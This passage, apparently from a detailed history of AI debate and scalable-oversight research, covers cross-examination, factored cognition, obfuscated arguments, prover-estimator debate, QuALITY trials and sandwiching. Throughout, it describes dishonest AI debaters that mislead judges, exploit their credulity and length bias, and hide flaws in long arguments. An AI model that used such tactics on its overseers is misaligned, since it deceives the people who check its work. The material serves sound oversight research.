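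Its solution was cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate, and show the answer to the judge. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent is challenging, so it can't choose the meaning that would help its side.

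- If the copy usually answers "only ice", the honest debater challenges step 2. Water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and an increase for the ice alone doesn't show that.
- If the copy usually answers "ice and air", the honest debater challenges step 1, because the air escapes and does not sink lower in the water.
- If the copy refuses to answer or says that neither is right, the honest debater rewords the question to meet any fair complaint. If the copy is still evasive, the honest debater shows the judge its reply.

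A copy that answers differently each time doesn't help the dishonest debater either, because the honest debater can ask it the same question about ten times and show the judge two contradictory answers. This questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge doesn't have to read all of it. But a dishonest debater could also pick out the one clumsy answer an honest opponent gave.

Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This could not work, because an opponent could always find a question that the list did not cover. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, solved this problem by suggesting that the opponent question a version of the debater that did not know what came later. Barnes and colleagues claim that, in the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends what debate can solve from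 PSPACE to NEXP, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

Human debaters can't be saved and copied like an AI system, so the team had to imitate the cross-examination rule. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer takes the debate back to the earlier round, the opponent commits to one meaning, and they replay the debate from there. This works only in good faith, because a losing debater could otherwise go back repeatedly. The team also designed, but had not tried, a version in which a teammate waits outside the room and later answers the same question without having seen the rest of the debate. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but this was an impression from debates between cooperative people, not a measured improvement.

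### What judges had to assume

Judges were also given new instructions to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and never misled them, instead of weighing the overall strength of the two cases. If a judge found compelling evidence that a debater had lied, that debater should lose. If both debaters agreed on a claim, the judge could take it as true. Looking for one lie is often much easier than comparing two long arguments about an unfamiliar subject.

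The assumption need not be true of real AI debaters. Barnes and colleagues argue that if an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time with a judge who makes this assumption, honesty is the best strategy. How the judge decides when both sides lie doesn't change that, but it may matter a great deal during training, when neither debater is yet completely honest. If judges reward only perfect honesty, a debater gains nothing by becoming a little less dishonest and may never learn to be honest. The human debates could not test this, because the experimenters always assigned one side to be honest.

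Judges also had to decide what an unchallenged objection meant. When a debate ended with objections unchallenged, the team told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted those objections. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this assumption was wrong. For example, an honest debater might have a 90% chance of winning after conceding an objection, but only an 80% chance of winning a round about it. Conceding is then the better choice even though the objection is probably mistaken.

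As a result, Barnes told Filan, a transcript is convincing only if the judge assumes that both sides played well and that the unchallenged answers were right. This is a lot to ask of people, and the experiments assumed that judges would follow their instructions. She could imagine a debater who ignores the question and tells the judge that something terrible will happen unless they vote for that debater. In policy debate, teams already argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them, whatever the merits of the question.

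### Fixable problems and deep ones

By August 2020, OpenAI was inviting outsiders to try to defeat the method. Its call, which the Alignment Newsletter also shared, sought people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that a dishonest strategy could win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour. The judges would again be Mechanical Turk workers, this time chosen through a selection process, and they would have five minutes to judge the final round. Recruits who wanted to prove the method wrong would provide a harder test than the earlier informal trials, in which the dishonest debaters may have been weak.

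Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what had been more like "fiddling around". She had once found debate unpromising because political debates are so dismal, but came to think that people had hardly tried to design debates to favour the truth. She thought the detailed rules mattered mainly because changing them helped show which problems were shallow and which were deep. Ambiguity and the failure to focus on the flaw seemed fixable, but false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find did not, and the team moved on to other methods.

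The evidence for the successful remedies is uneven. The iceberg example shows why an ambiguous argument works and how a single question can defeat it, and readers can check that reasoning without data. The published accounts do not establish how often real judges would reach the right answer under the full rules.

### Ought's attempts to divide up the thinking

A debate follows one path through an argument, so it needs only two debaters and a judge. Barnes told Filan that simulating a complete tree of 30 questions would take 30 people, because none of them may know what the others have seen. Ought was trying to simulate such trees to study factored cognition, the idea that a group can solve a hard problem even if each member sees only a small piece. Amplification depends directly on this idea, and debate does too if the judge is to decide a large question by looking at one narrow claim.

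Ought (2018) began with seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, they split up the work of answering reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and each person worked for about 90 seconds at a time. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. In another series, people worked on mathematical programming puzzles in 10-minute turns and left notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so the low number may be weak evidence about the effect of splitting up the work. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

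In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up a task to splitting up the evaluation of answers, which is often easier than producing them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game very close to debate. A judge has to decide what a music critic thought of an album but can read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts have read the review, and one of them is trying to trick the judge. The judge may ask up to six questions. Each question goes to a new judge, who must choose between the two experts' answers in the same way. This continues until a judge can decide without asking any questions. The experts may lie about everything except quotations and where they appear in the text.

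Ought had not been able to show that this worked reliably. In one tree of questions, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which made the game even more like a debate. It had also hoped that players would discover good ways to question the experts by trying to win. But many of their methods suited only this game and these album reviews, so Ought decided to design strategies itself. Even skilled players made occasional mistakes, and Ought planned to give each piece of work to several people.

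#### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a more controlled experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Judges never saw the review. Each saw one step of the argument, such as a smaller claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that claim was to be true.

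Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. At least four people judged each step. A main claim passed only if every step in its argument passed.

Ought also tested two simpler versions, one with only the main claim and one that added quotations but no smaller claims. Judges who saw only the main claim guessed correctly on 20 of 51, so they had no useful prior belief. The table shows results for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

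| What judges evaluated | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 100% (only two accepted) | 8% | 55% |
| Claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Full argument, one step at a time | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought saw the data before choosing how to combine several people's estimates for a step and how high the combined estimate had to be. With two other reasonable choices of settings, accuracy for full arguments fell to 59% and 55%. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. Even with the best settings, the judges rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

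Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, including steps whose claims were false. The setting that worked best for full arguments relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step, which corrected for this tendency. Judges' readiness to believe is a systematic error that a skilled liar could learn to exploit.

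Ought also examined individual mistakes in a more ordinary setting. Judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they overlooked that an important piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's pleasure that the film was spreading, but none showed that the reviewer was pleased because of the politics. The reviewer in fact cared about the film's artistic view of history.

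The expert on the other side couldn't say this, because rebuttals could contain only quotations and no sentence in the review stated the flaw. The same restriction caused trouble with a claim that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear only from remarks scattered through the review. The format was therefore partly responsible for the judges' mistakes. OpenAI's debaters, by contrast, could state objections in their own words.

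The method wrongly rejected 12 true claims at this setting. Mistakes by the experts who had built the arguments contributed substantially to eight of these rejections. In other cases, the evidence was hard to divide into pieces. For example, a reviewer may praise a film over a whole paragraph without saying in any one sentence that it is good.

Ought concluded that judges can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones by evaluating one step at a time, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It listed weaknesses in its experiment. Its employees had written both the claims and the arguments, and had chosen claims that suited short arguments. Many participants judged more than one step of the same argument, although Ought excluded judgments from people who said this had influenced them.

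Ought had also not shown that full arguments worked better than quotations alone. This matters because the hope behind factored cognition is that longer arguments let people check claims they could not otherwise assess. Ought wanted to go on to arguments five levels deep and eventually to claims about whole collections of books, but its later posts turned to forecasting and Elicit, an AI research assistant.

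## False arguments whose flaw nobody can find, 2020 to 2025

Rule changes could deal with evasion and ambiguity, but in December 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a failure they could not fix, the obfuscated argument problem. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters are sure the conclusion is wrong, so they know the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

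In the 2018 design, a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, a rule Irving and colleagues chose so that short debates could work. This rule doesn't help an honest debater who can't find the flaw. OpenAI's later rule, which lets a debater accept a penalty to choose where the debate goes next, fails for the same reason.

### How length hides a mistake

Barnes and Christiano define the problem by the following conditions.

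- A few flawed steps are enough to make the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is so long that checking steps at random will probably miss them.
- Neither debater knows which steps are flawed, so the honest debater can say only that each has a small chance of being wrong.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false step. In the other 98% of cases, the judge sees 20 correct steps, as they would if the argument were sound.

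A long argument can be likely to contain an error even when we can be confident about each step. If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Judges could protect themselves by rejecting every long argument that a single error would ruin, but they would also reject some correct ones. When the honest debater makes a correct argument of this kind, the dishonest debater can claim that it contains a mistake too well hidden to find. The honest debater would like to answer that the opponent would have found any real mistake by now, but that may not be true, or the honest debater may know it only from experience that the judge doesn't share. The judge hears one debater say the argument is probably sound and the other say it probably isn't, and every step the judge checks looks fine.

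### The RSA-2048 illustration

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has smaller factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them.

The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself, and offers the result of a primality test with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it has none, picks a number X, and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which one, they could factor the number. If the debate continues, the ranges get narrower and almost every claim about them is true. The dishonest debater can also insist that there is an error somewhere in the proof that the test is reliable.

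Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody could then find a mistake in the proof, that would count in the proof's favour. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about cases with no such warning sign, and pointed out that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

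Years before 2020, Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility of false arguments whose flaw nobody could find. The new claim in 2020 was that dishonest debaters could often produce such arguments in ordinary language.

### What the physics debates showed

Barnes and Christiano published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is laid out as a tree, in which claims rest on smaller claims below them. There seemed to be no easy way to find the mistake without reading every claim, and at the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained it. As far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying.

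Honest arguments were also long. Partly written trees for correct answers had about 30 claims when less than half of the tree was filled in. In one tree, about three icebergs, only one branch had reached a final claim after more than 20 claims. Its writer also thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge examined one particular claim, and would need to restructure that part.

The final claims were hard to judge too. The debaters' probabilities for them differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable. A judge who is 99% confident in each of 30 independent claims should be only 74% confident that all of them hold.

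Such small differences also make it harder to reward honesty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate turns out closer wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. OpenAI's solution was a scoring rule that heavily penalizes overconfidence when the claim turns out to be false. This gives debaters a reason to state honest probabilities, but it doesn't help anyone find the flaw in an argument.

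The evidence that dishonest debaters can reliably produce such arguments is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written a number of these arguments, reviewed them and judged that a debater could get good at producing them. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". How hard the flaws are to find may also depend on the subject. Barnes could sense that an argument in mechanics looked suspicious because she knew that reasoning about energy is usually simpler, but she would have had no idea in quantum physics.

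### Why a better judge does not help

The failure lies first in assumption 3, that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument and show it to the judge. A judge could rule correctly on every claim they see and still be unable to decide the debate, because nobody can show them the false one. OpenAI accepted only crowdworkers who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected attentive judges who knew less than the debaters, but a judge's attention doesn't help the honest debater find the flaw.

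The judge's ignorance does matter in one respect. An expert who has solved many similar problems may feel that an argument takes a needlessly messy route. A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was suspicious, but OpenAI's side replied that such a feeling is hard to justify to someone without the same experience. An argument's structure isn't a dependable warning either, because a layperson can't follow the shortcuts that experts use, so even honest debaters may have to give different reasons from the ones that convinced them.

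Barnes and Christiano therefore gave up the hope that debate could confirm any conclusion supported by steps people can understand, however many steps it took. They now thought that people could essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the debaters' own computing resources. Debate might still handle arguments too long for an unaided person, but only if those arguments were short compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn them.

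If debaters are limited to fast computation, debate lets the judge decide at most the problems in MA, not all those in PSPACE or NEXP. MA is close to NP, the class that Irving and colleagues compared with ordinary human feedback, except that the checker may make random choices. One reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's. Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out.

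This excludes much expert knowledge. Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. An AI system may likewise rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training, without a record of the cases that support it. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, because it can break a question into parts that the AI doesn't know how to answer.

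Barnes and Christiano then looked for ways to trust what models learn from data. One idea, later called imitative generalisation, is to have a system produce instructions that people can read and assess. Barnes gave the example of a classifier that learns to recognise huskies by the snow in the background. People who saw "snow means husky" written down would reject it, even if it fitted every training picture. She told Filan that no version of the idea yet seemed practical. Barnes and Christiano thought machine learning experiments or theory would suit this work better than human experiments, and by April 2021 Barnes was no longer working on debate.

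### Testing whether the opponent is bluffing

The problem remained open. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the opponent of an obfuscated argument "can do no better than random guessing", and describes finding a remedy as an area of active research.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (June 2024) proposed letting one debater, Bob, test whether the other, Alice, could answer the kind of question her argument relied on. If Alice claims that a large number has no factors in various ranges, Bob multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. Bob knows the factors, so he can expose a false answer. This works only if Bob can make test questions that Alice can't distinguish from real ones, and for some problems in cryptography it is hard to make even one question with a known answer. A reader also objected that Alice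 could say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against her only if the test was as hard as the original question, and that nobody knew how to make that condition precise.

Another reader suspected that such arguments are possible only in special circumstances, because the chance of error has to be spread over many steps. The reply was that weaker forms are common, for example when Alice claims to have found the best of many options, but that Bob can usually expose them if he has more resources.

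### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gave a more developed answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that obfuscation had let a dishonest debater force a draw. The new protocol is meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. Alice, the prover, makes an argument, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the flaw.

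1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw using Bob's probability earns Alice a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into smaller claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
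4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each smaller claim true or false, which implies an answer to the larger claim. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.
5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
6. At the last claim, a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, and human judgement decides whether the claim holds. This verdict replaces the random draw in the final score.

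In each round, Alice's score is a weight multiplied by a(m − p), where p is Bob's earlier probability and m is 1 if the draw or the judge supports the claim and 0 if not. The value of a is 1 if Alice said Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right.

Suppose Alice's argument needs all ten of its claims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Under the earlier rules, Bob had to pick the false claim and had a one in ten chance of being right. Now he can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true. If Alice says that 90% is too low for one of the claims and sends it to the judge, nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so Alice can't expect to gain from a mistake that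 neither side can locate.

### The stability condition

Bob could use the same trick against an honest argument. If all ten claims are true, he can give each a 90% chance of being true and say that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each claim, so Alice can point out only a small error in any one claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each of the smaller claims it rests on has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For an argument that needs all ten of its claims to hold, ρ is 10, because ten 10% chances of error can add up to certainty that at least one claim is wrong.

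Arguments from many pieces of evidence do better. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the question is what most studies show. Reversing about 100 of the 400 would remove the majority. If Bob chose those 100 at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being reversed. A 25% doubt about each one is therefore enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round. Spreading his largest error over the next set of claims lets Bob make it at most ρ times smaller, so the higher stakes cancel out the benefit. An honest Alice keeps choosing the claim where Bob is most wrong, until either his probabilities contradict each other or the judge's verdict contradicts him.

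### What the theorem proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate with d levels of smaller claims. If Alice can answer every claim in a stable argument, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she is sometimes dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 80% of the time, for example, she gets at most about 80% of that amount. Bob's strategy needs only moderately more computation than Alice's, and it works even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

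Stability also determines how many debates training requires. If each claim splits into ten smaller ones over three levels, a Bob who chose claims at random would catch a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. When ρ is 4, the rate improves to roughly once in 4³, or 64, debates. But if every claim must hold, ρ is 10 and the rate is once in 1,000 again.

The proof that Bob has a good strategy starts with a Bob who treats all possibilities as equally likely. It adjusts his probabilities whenever Alice could distinguish them from the truth, and shows that the adjustments must stop after a limited number. This proves that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure because each adjustment requires the true answers, so training would have to find him another way. The bound on his computation also grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims. For ten claims it includes a factor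 of about a billion, so the guarantee is useful only when Alice makes a few claims at a time.

The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, was wrong because it defined stability using each claim's probability given the others, instead of each claim's probability on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and co-wrote the July 2026 revision.

The result concerns average rewards in training, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question. It assumes that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, because otherwise the argument fails. The theorem also assumes that the human verdict on the last claim is correct.

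### Does it solve the problem?

Barnes praised the theory in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that explains the method. But she did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading", but the 2026 revision kept it.

In her view, prover-estimator debate does not solve the examples from 2020. The task was always to tell false arguments from correct ones that look equally fragile. Judges could already avoid being fooled by rejecting both kinds, and the protocol also gives up correct arguments that are unstable. She noted that its stability condition excludes proofs in which every step must be right.

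Brown-Cohen and Irving had conceded much of this in the post, where they wrote that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving said he agreed with Barnes's comment. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, disagreed about the result's importance and thought it should be significant news to most people who knew of the problem. Both positions are reasonable, because removing the reward for false arguments whose flaw nobody can find is useful, but Barnes and Christiano's physics questions would still need stable arguments that a layperson could follow.

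Barnes thought there might be false arguments whose flaw nobody can find. Her honest debaters in 2020 may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could detect when debaters know enough to find a flaw quickly, as they do with the proof of a primality test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

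Relying on independent evidence gives the judge a new task. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are really independent. Three studies that share a faulty measurement, for example, provide much less support than they seem to. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if judges were predictably biased, such as by rating cheerful claims as more probable. Irving answered that this could break the method and called it "a big issue".

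The discussion returned to human experiments. Irving wanted more of them, along with datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments, because he thought later studies of scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau suggested debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which only the debaters can see the proof. Barnes wanted well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a high absolute standard like OpenAI's earlier 90% target. She argued that showing a statistically significant gain over a baseline takes so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

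## The first controlled trials, 2022

OpenAI's debates had no baseline, and Ought's experiment covered only about fifty arguments. In 2022 a New York University team led by Alicia Parrish ran two larger trials that compared judges who saw written arguments with judges who did not. The arguments did not make judges more accurate in either trial.

### Reading time as the information gap

Both trials took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. Most of the texts are science fiction stories, and a typical text is about 5,000 words long. Writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, read a whole text and then wrote questions with four possible answers.

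Five people tried each question with only 40 seconds to skim or search the text. The questions that most of them got wrong, about half of the total, form the hard subset. Other people read the whole text without a time limit, and the researchers dropped any question that most of these readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. When three new readers answered a sample of 367 questions, their majority vote was right on 93.5% of the questions, and on 89.1% of those in the hard subset.

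A long text creates a workable information gap. Anyone can become an expert on a story in about twenty minutes of reading, so experimenters do not need to recruit physicists willing to argue dishonestly. Someone who has not read the story usually cannot find the answer by searching for a phrase. The experimenters know the right answer, the wrong ones are plausible, and a judge can check a quotation without reading the rest. Irving and Askell had asked for most of these properties. But unlike in OpenAI's physics puzzles, the gap is only in knowledge, because every judge could have understood the story given time to read it.

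In both trials judges could open the story itself, and only a time limit kept them from reading it all.

### One argument for each answer, April 2022

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers, chosen from 112 applicants, read the stories. For each question, a writer argued for one option in at most 500 characters and attached one to three quotations. Nobody told the writers which option was correct until they had finished. For each judge they convinced, they earned a bonus of $0.10 if their option was right and $0.50 if it was wrong. The published data contain two arguments for each of 1,472 questions.

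The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. They alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with quotations and arguments. Three workers judged each question, and no worker judged the same question in more than one condition. They could study the question for as long as they liked, then had 90 seconds with the story and any quotations or arguments, plus 30 seconds to settle on an answer.

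Judges did best when they saw quotations without arguments. The table divides the results by how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Some wrong answers had fooled most people who skimmed the story, some had seemed the best decoy to people who read it in full, and about half met both criteria.

| What judges had | Wrong answer fooled skimmers only | Wrong answer was full readers' best decoy only | Both |
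|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding arguments took away about 2 to 5 of those points.

Judges seem to have made little use of the arguments. Their median time was 54 seconds with quotations alone and 57 seconds with both quotations and arguments, although most people would need about 40 seconds to read two full-length arguments. They must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 51 said they had used the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or stopped using them because they found them too misleading. Workers who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them, but those who reported reading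 the quotations did better.

Judges also favoured the side that offered more material. Each extra quotation made them about 4 percentage points more likely to choose an option, and every ten extra words of argument added about 1 point. Extra quotations may be real evidence, but length did not indicate which answer was right, because correct and incorrect arguments did not differ significantly in length. A debater could learn to exploit this preference during training.

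Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments may have failed because each writer worked alone. Nobody could point out what a misleading argument had left out, so debate might need several turns. They thought the time limit was a less likely cause, because accuracy in a pilot was nearly the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, though they acknowledged that even 120 seconds might be too short. They described the trial as a case study and said it was not strong evidence against debate in general.

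### Adding a reply, October 2022

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the next trial, in which each side could answer the other. The researchers hired new writers to reply to the arguments from the first trial, and again paid a larger bonus for winning with the wrong answer.

One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The side defending the wrong answer argued that a character hints at bounty hunters, and in its reply insisted that context clues made them likely. The other side replied that the story never mentions any.

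The researchers chose their judges more carefully this time, hiring 32 freelancers for a pilot and keeping the 16 who did best. Judges had up to five minutes to give a first answer, then up to five more once the replies appeared. In the comparison condition, they saw the story and the quotations but no arguments.

Judges answered on a seven-point scale and could abstain by choosing the midpoint. At first, the bonuses made answering worthwhile only for judges who were at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, so the researchers changed the bonuses to raise this threshold to 75%. The table shows the judges' final answers, after they had seen everything.

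| Confidence needed to make answering worthwhile | What judges had besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

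Arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, with or without replies. With the 60% threshold, judges who read arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the replies and 72.2% afterwards. With the 75% threshold, their accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, but judges without arguments improved almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%. Extra time with the story could explain both gains.

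Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. Members of the team rated a sample of the arguments and replies, and each kind averaged above 7 out of 10. They also found that 85% to 90% of the replies clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer.

The choice of questions may have mattered more. The raters noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation, with one answer merely better than the other. Barnes had met a related problem in her own debates about a short story. Debaters believed the text implied something but often could not say which words had convinced them, so they had no evidence to show the judge.

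Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions, and that it may do harm when judges have little reason to abstain. They left open whether it could help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

### How far the null results reach

These trials tested whether people benefit from reading two prepared cases, with or without one reply to each. The judges could not ask the writers anything, because the writers had finished before the judges began. The two sides also had too few rounds to narrow their dispute to a single claim, as they are meant to do under the 2018 proposal. Concluding that debate does not help people would therefore go well beyond these results.

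Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation for the results. In the April trial, judges learned after every question whether they had been right. They improved by about 4 percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, and the improvement was similar in each condition. In October, judges had already taken part in a pilot and saw their bonus after each question. But nobody trained them to judge arguments, as OpenAI had done with its judges, for instance by telling them to look for a single clear lie.

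Access to the story made the baseline hard to beat. In April, judges with only the story were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In October, they had up to ten minutes with a text that takes about twenty to read. They could also search the text, for example to check whether it mentioned bounty hunters.

The baseline also included some of the debaters' work, since the writers had picked the quotations, and most versions of debate make choosing evidence for the judge to check part of a debater's job. In April, quotations and arguments together raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points over the story alone. The null result therefore applies to the arguments themselves, and any benefit came from the quotations.

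The April trial was probably large enough to detect a modest effect. If three workers judged each of the 1,472 published questions in every condition, each condition had about 4,400 judgments. Chance alone would then rarely produce a difference of 3 points, although the estimate is less precise than the number of judgments suggests because the same workers judged repeatedly. The October trial was much less sensitive because it had 16 judges, and the reported statistics suggest that only 13 of them entered the main analysis. It could have missed a benefit of several points. However, judges with arguments gave fewer correct answers than judges without them under both thresholds, before and after the replies.

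Samuel Bowman, whose research group ran the trials, took the first result as only a very slight reason to think debate would be hard to use in practice. After the second, he was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not about using it for this task with so little time and discussion. The group's next experiment, in 2023, hid the story from judges and let them question the debaters, and it did find a benefit.

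### Sandwiching and the unreliable assistant

Bowman was also working at Anthropic, where he led a different kind of experiment on human oversight, with Askell among his co-authors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people questioned an AI model that often made mistakes. The team based the experiment on "sandwiching", a design that Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had proposed in 2021.

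In sandwiching, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who assess the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training would try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature.

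The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with an AI more capable than any person. They have a knowledgeable but untrustworthy system and no simple way to check its answers. Here, though, the experts can tell the researchers afterwards whether the method worked. If it fails, the researchers improve it and try again until non-experts succeed at the first attempt on new tasks.

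Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants only chat with the model, without retraining it, and by replacing the experts with an answer key. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. Another answered QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit. Questions in both sets had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy, compared with 50% in Parrish's trials.

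Each group had five people, who answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The design called for people who needed the model's help, so the researchers excluded one person from each group who did well unaided, with scores of 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding these two made it harder to observe cases in which the model was no help.

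| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, without the model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
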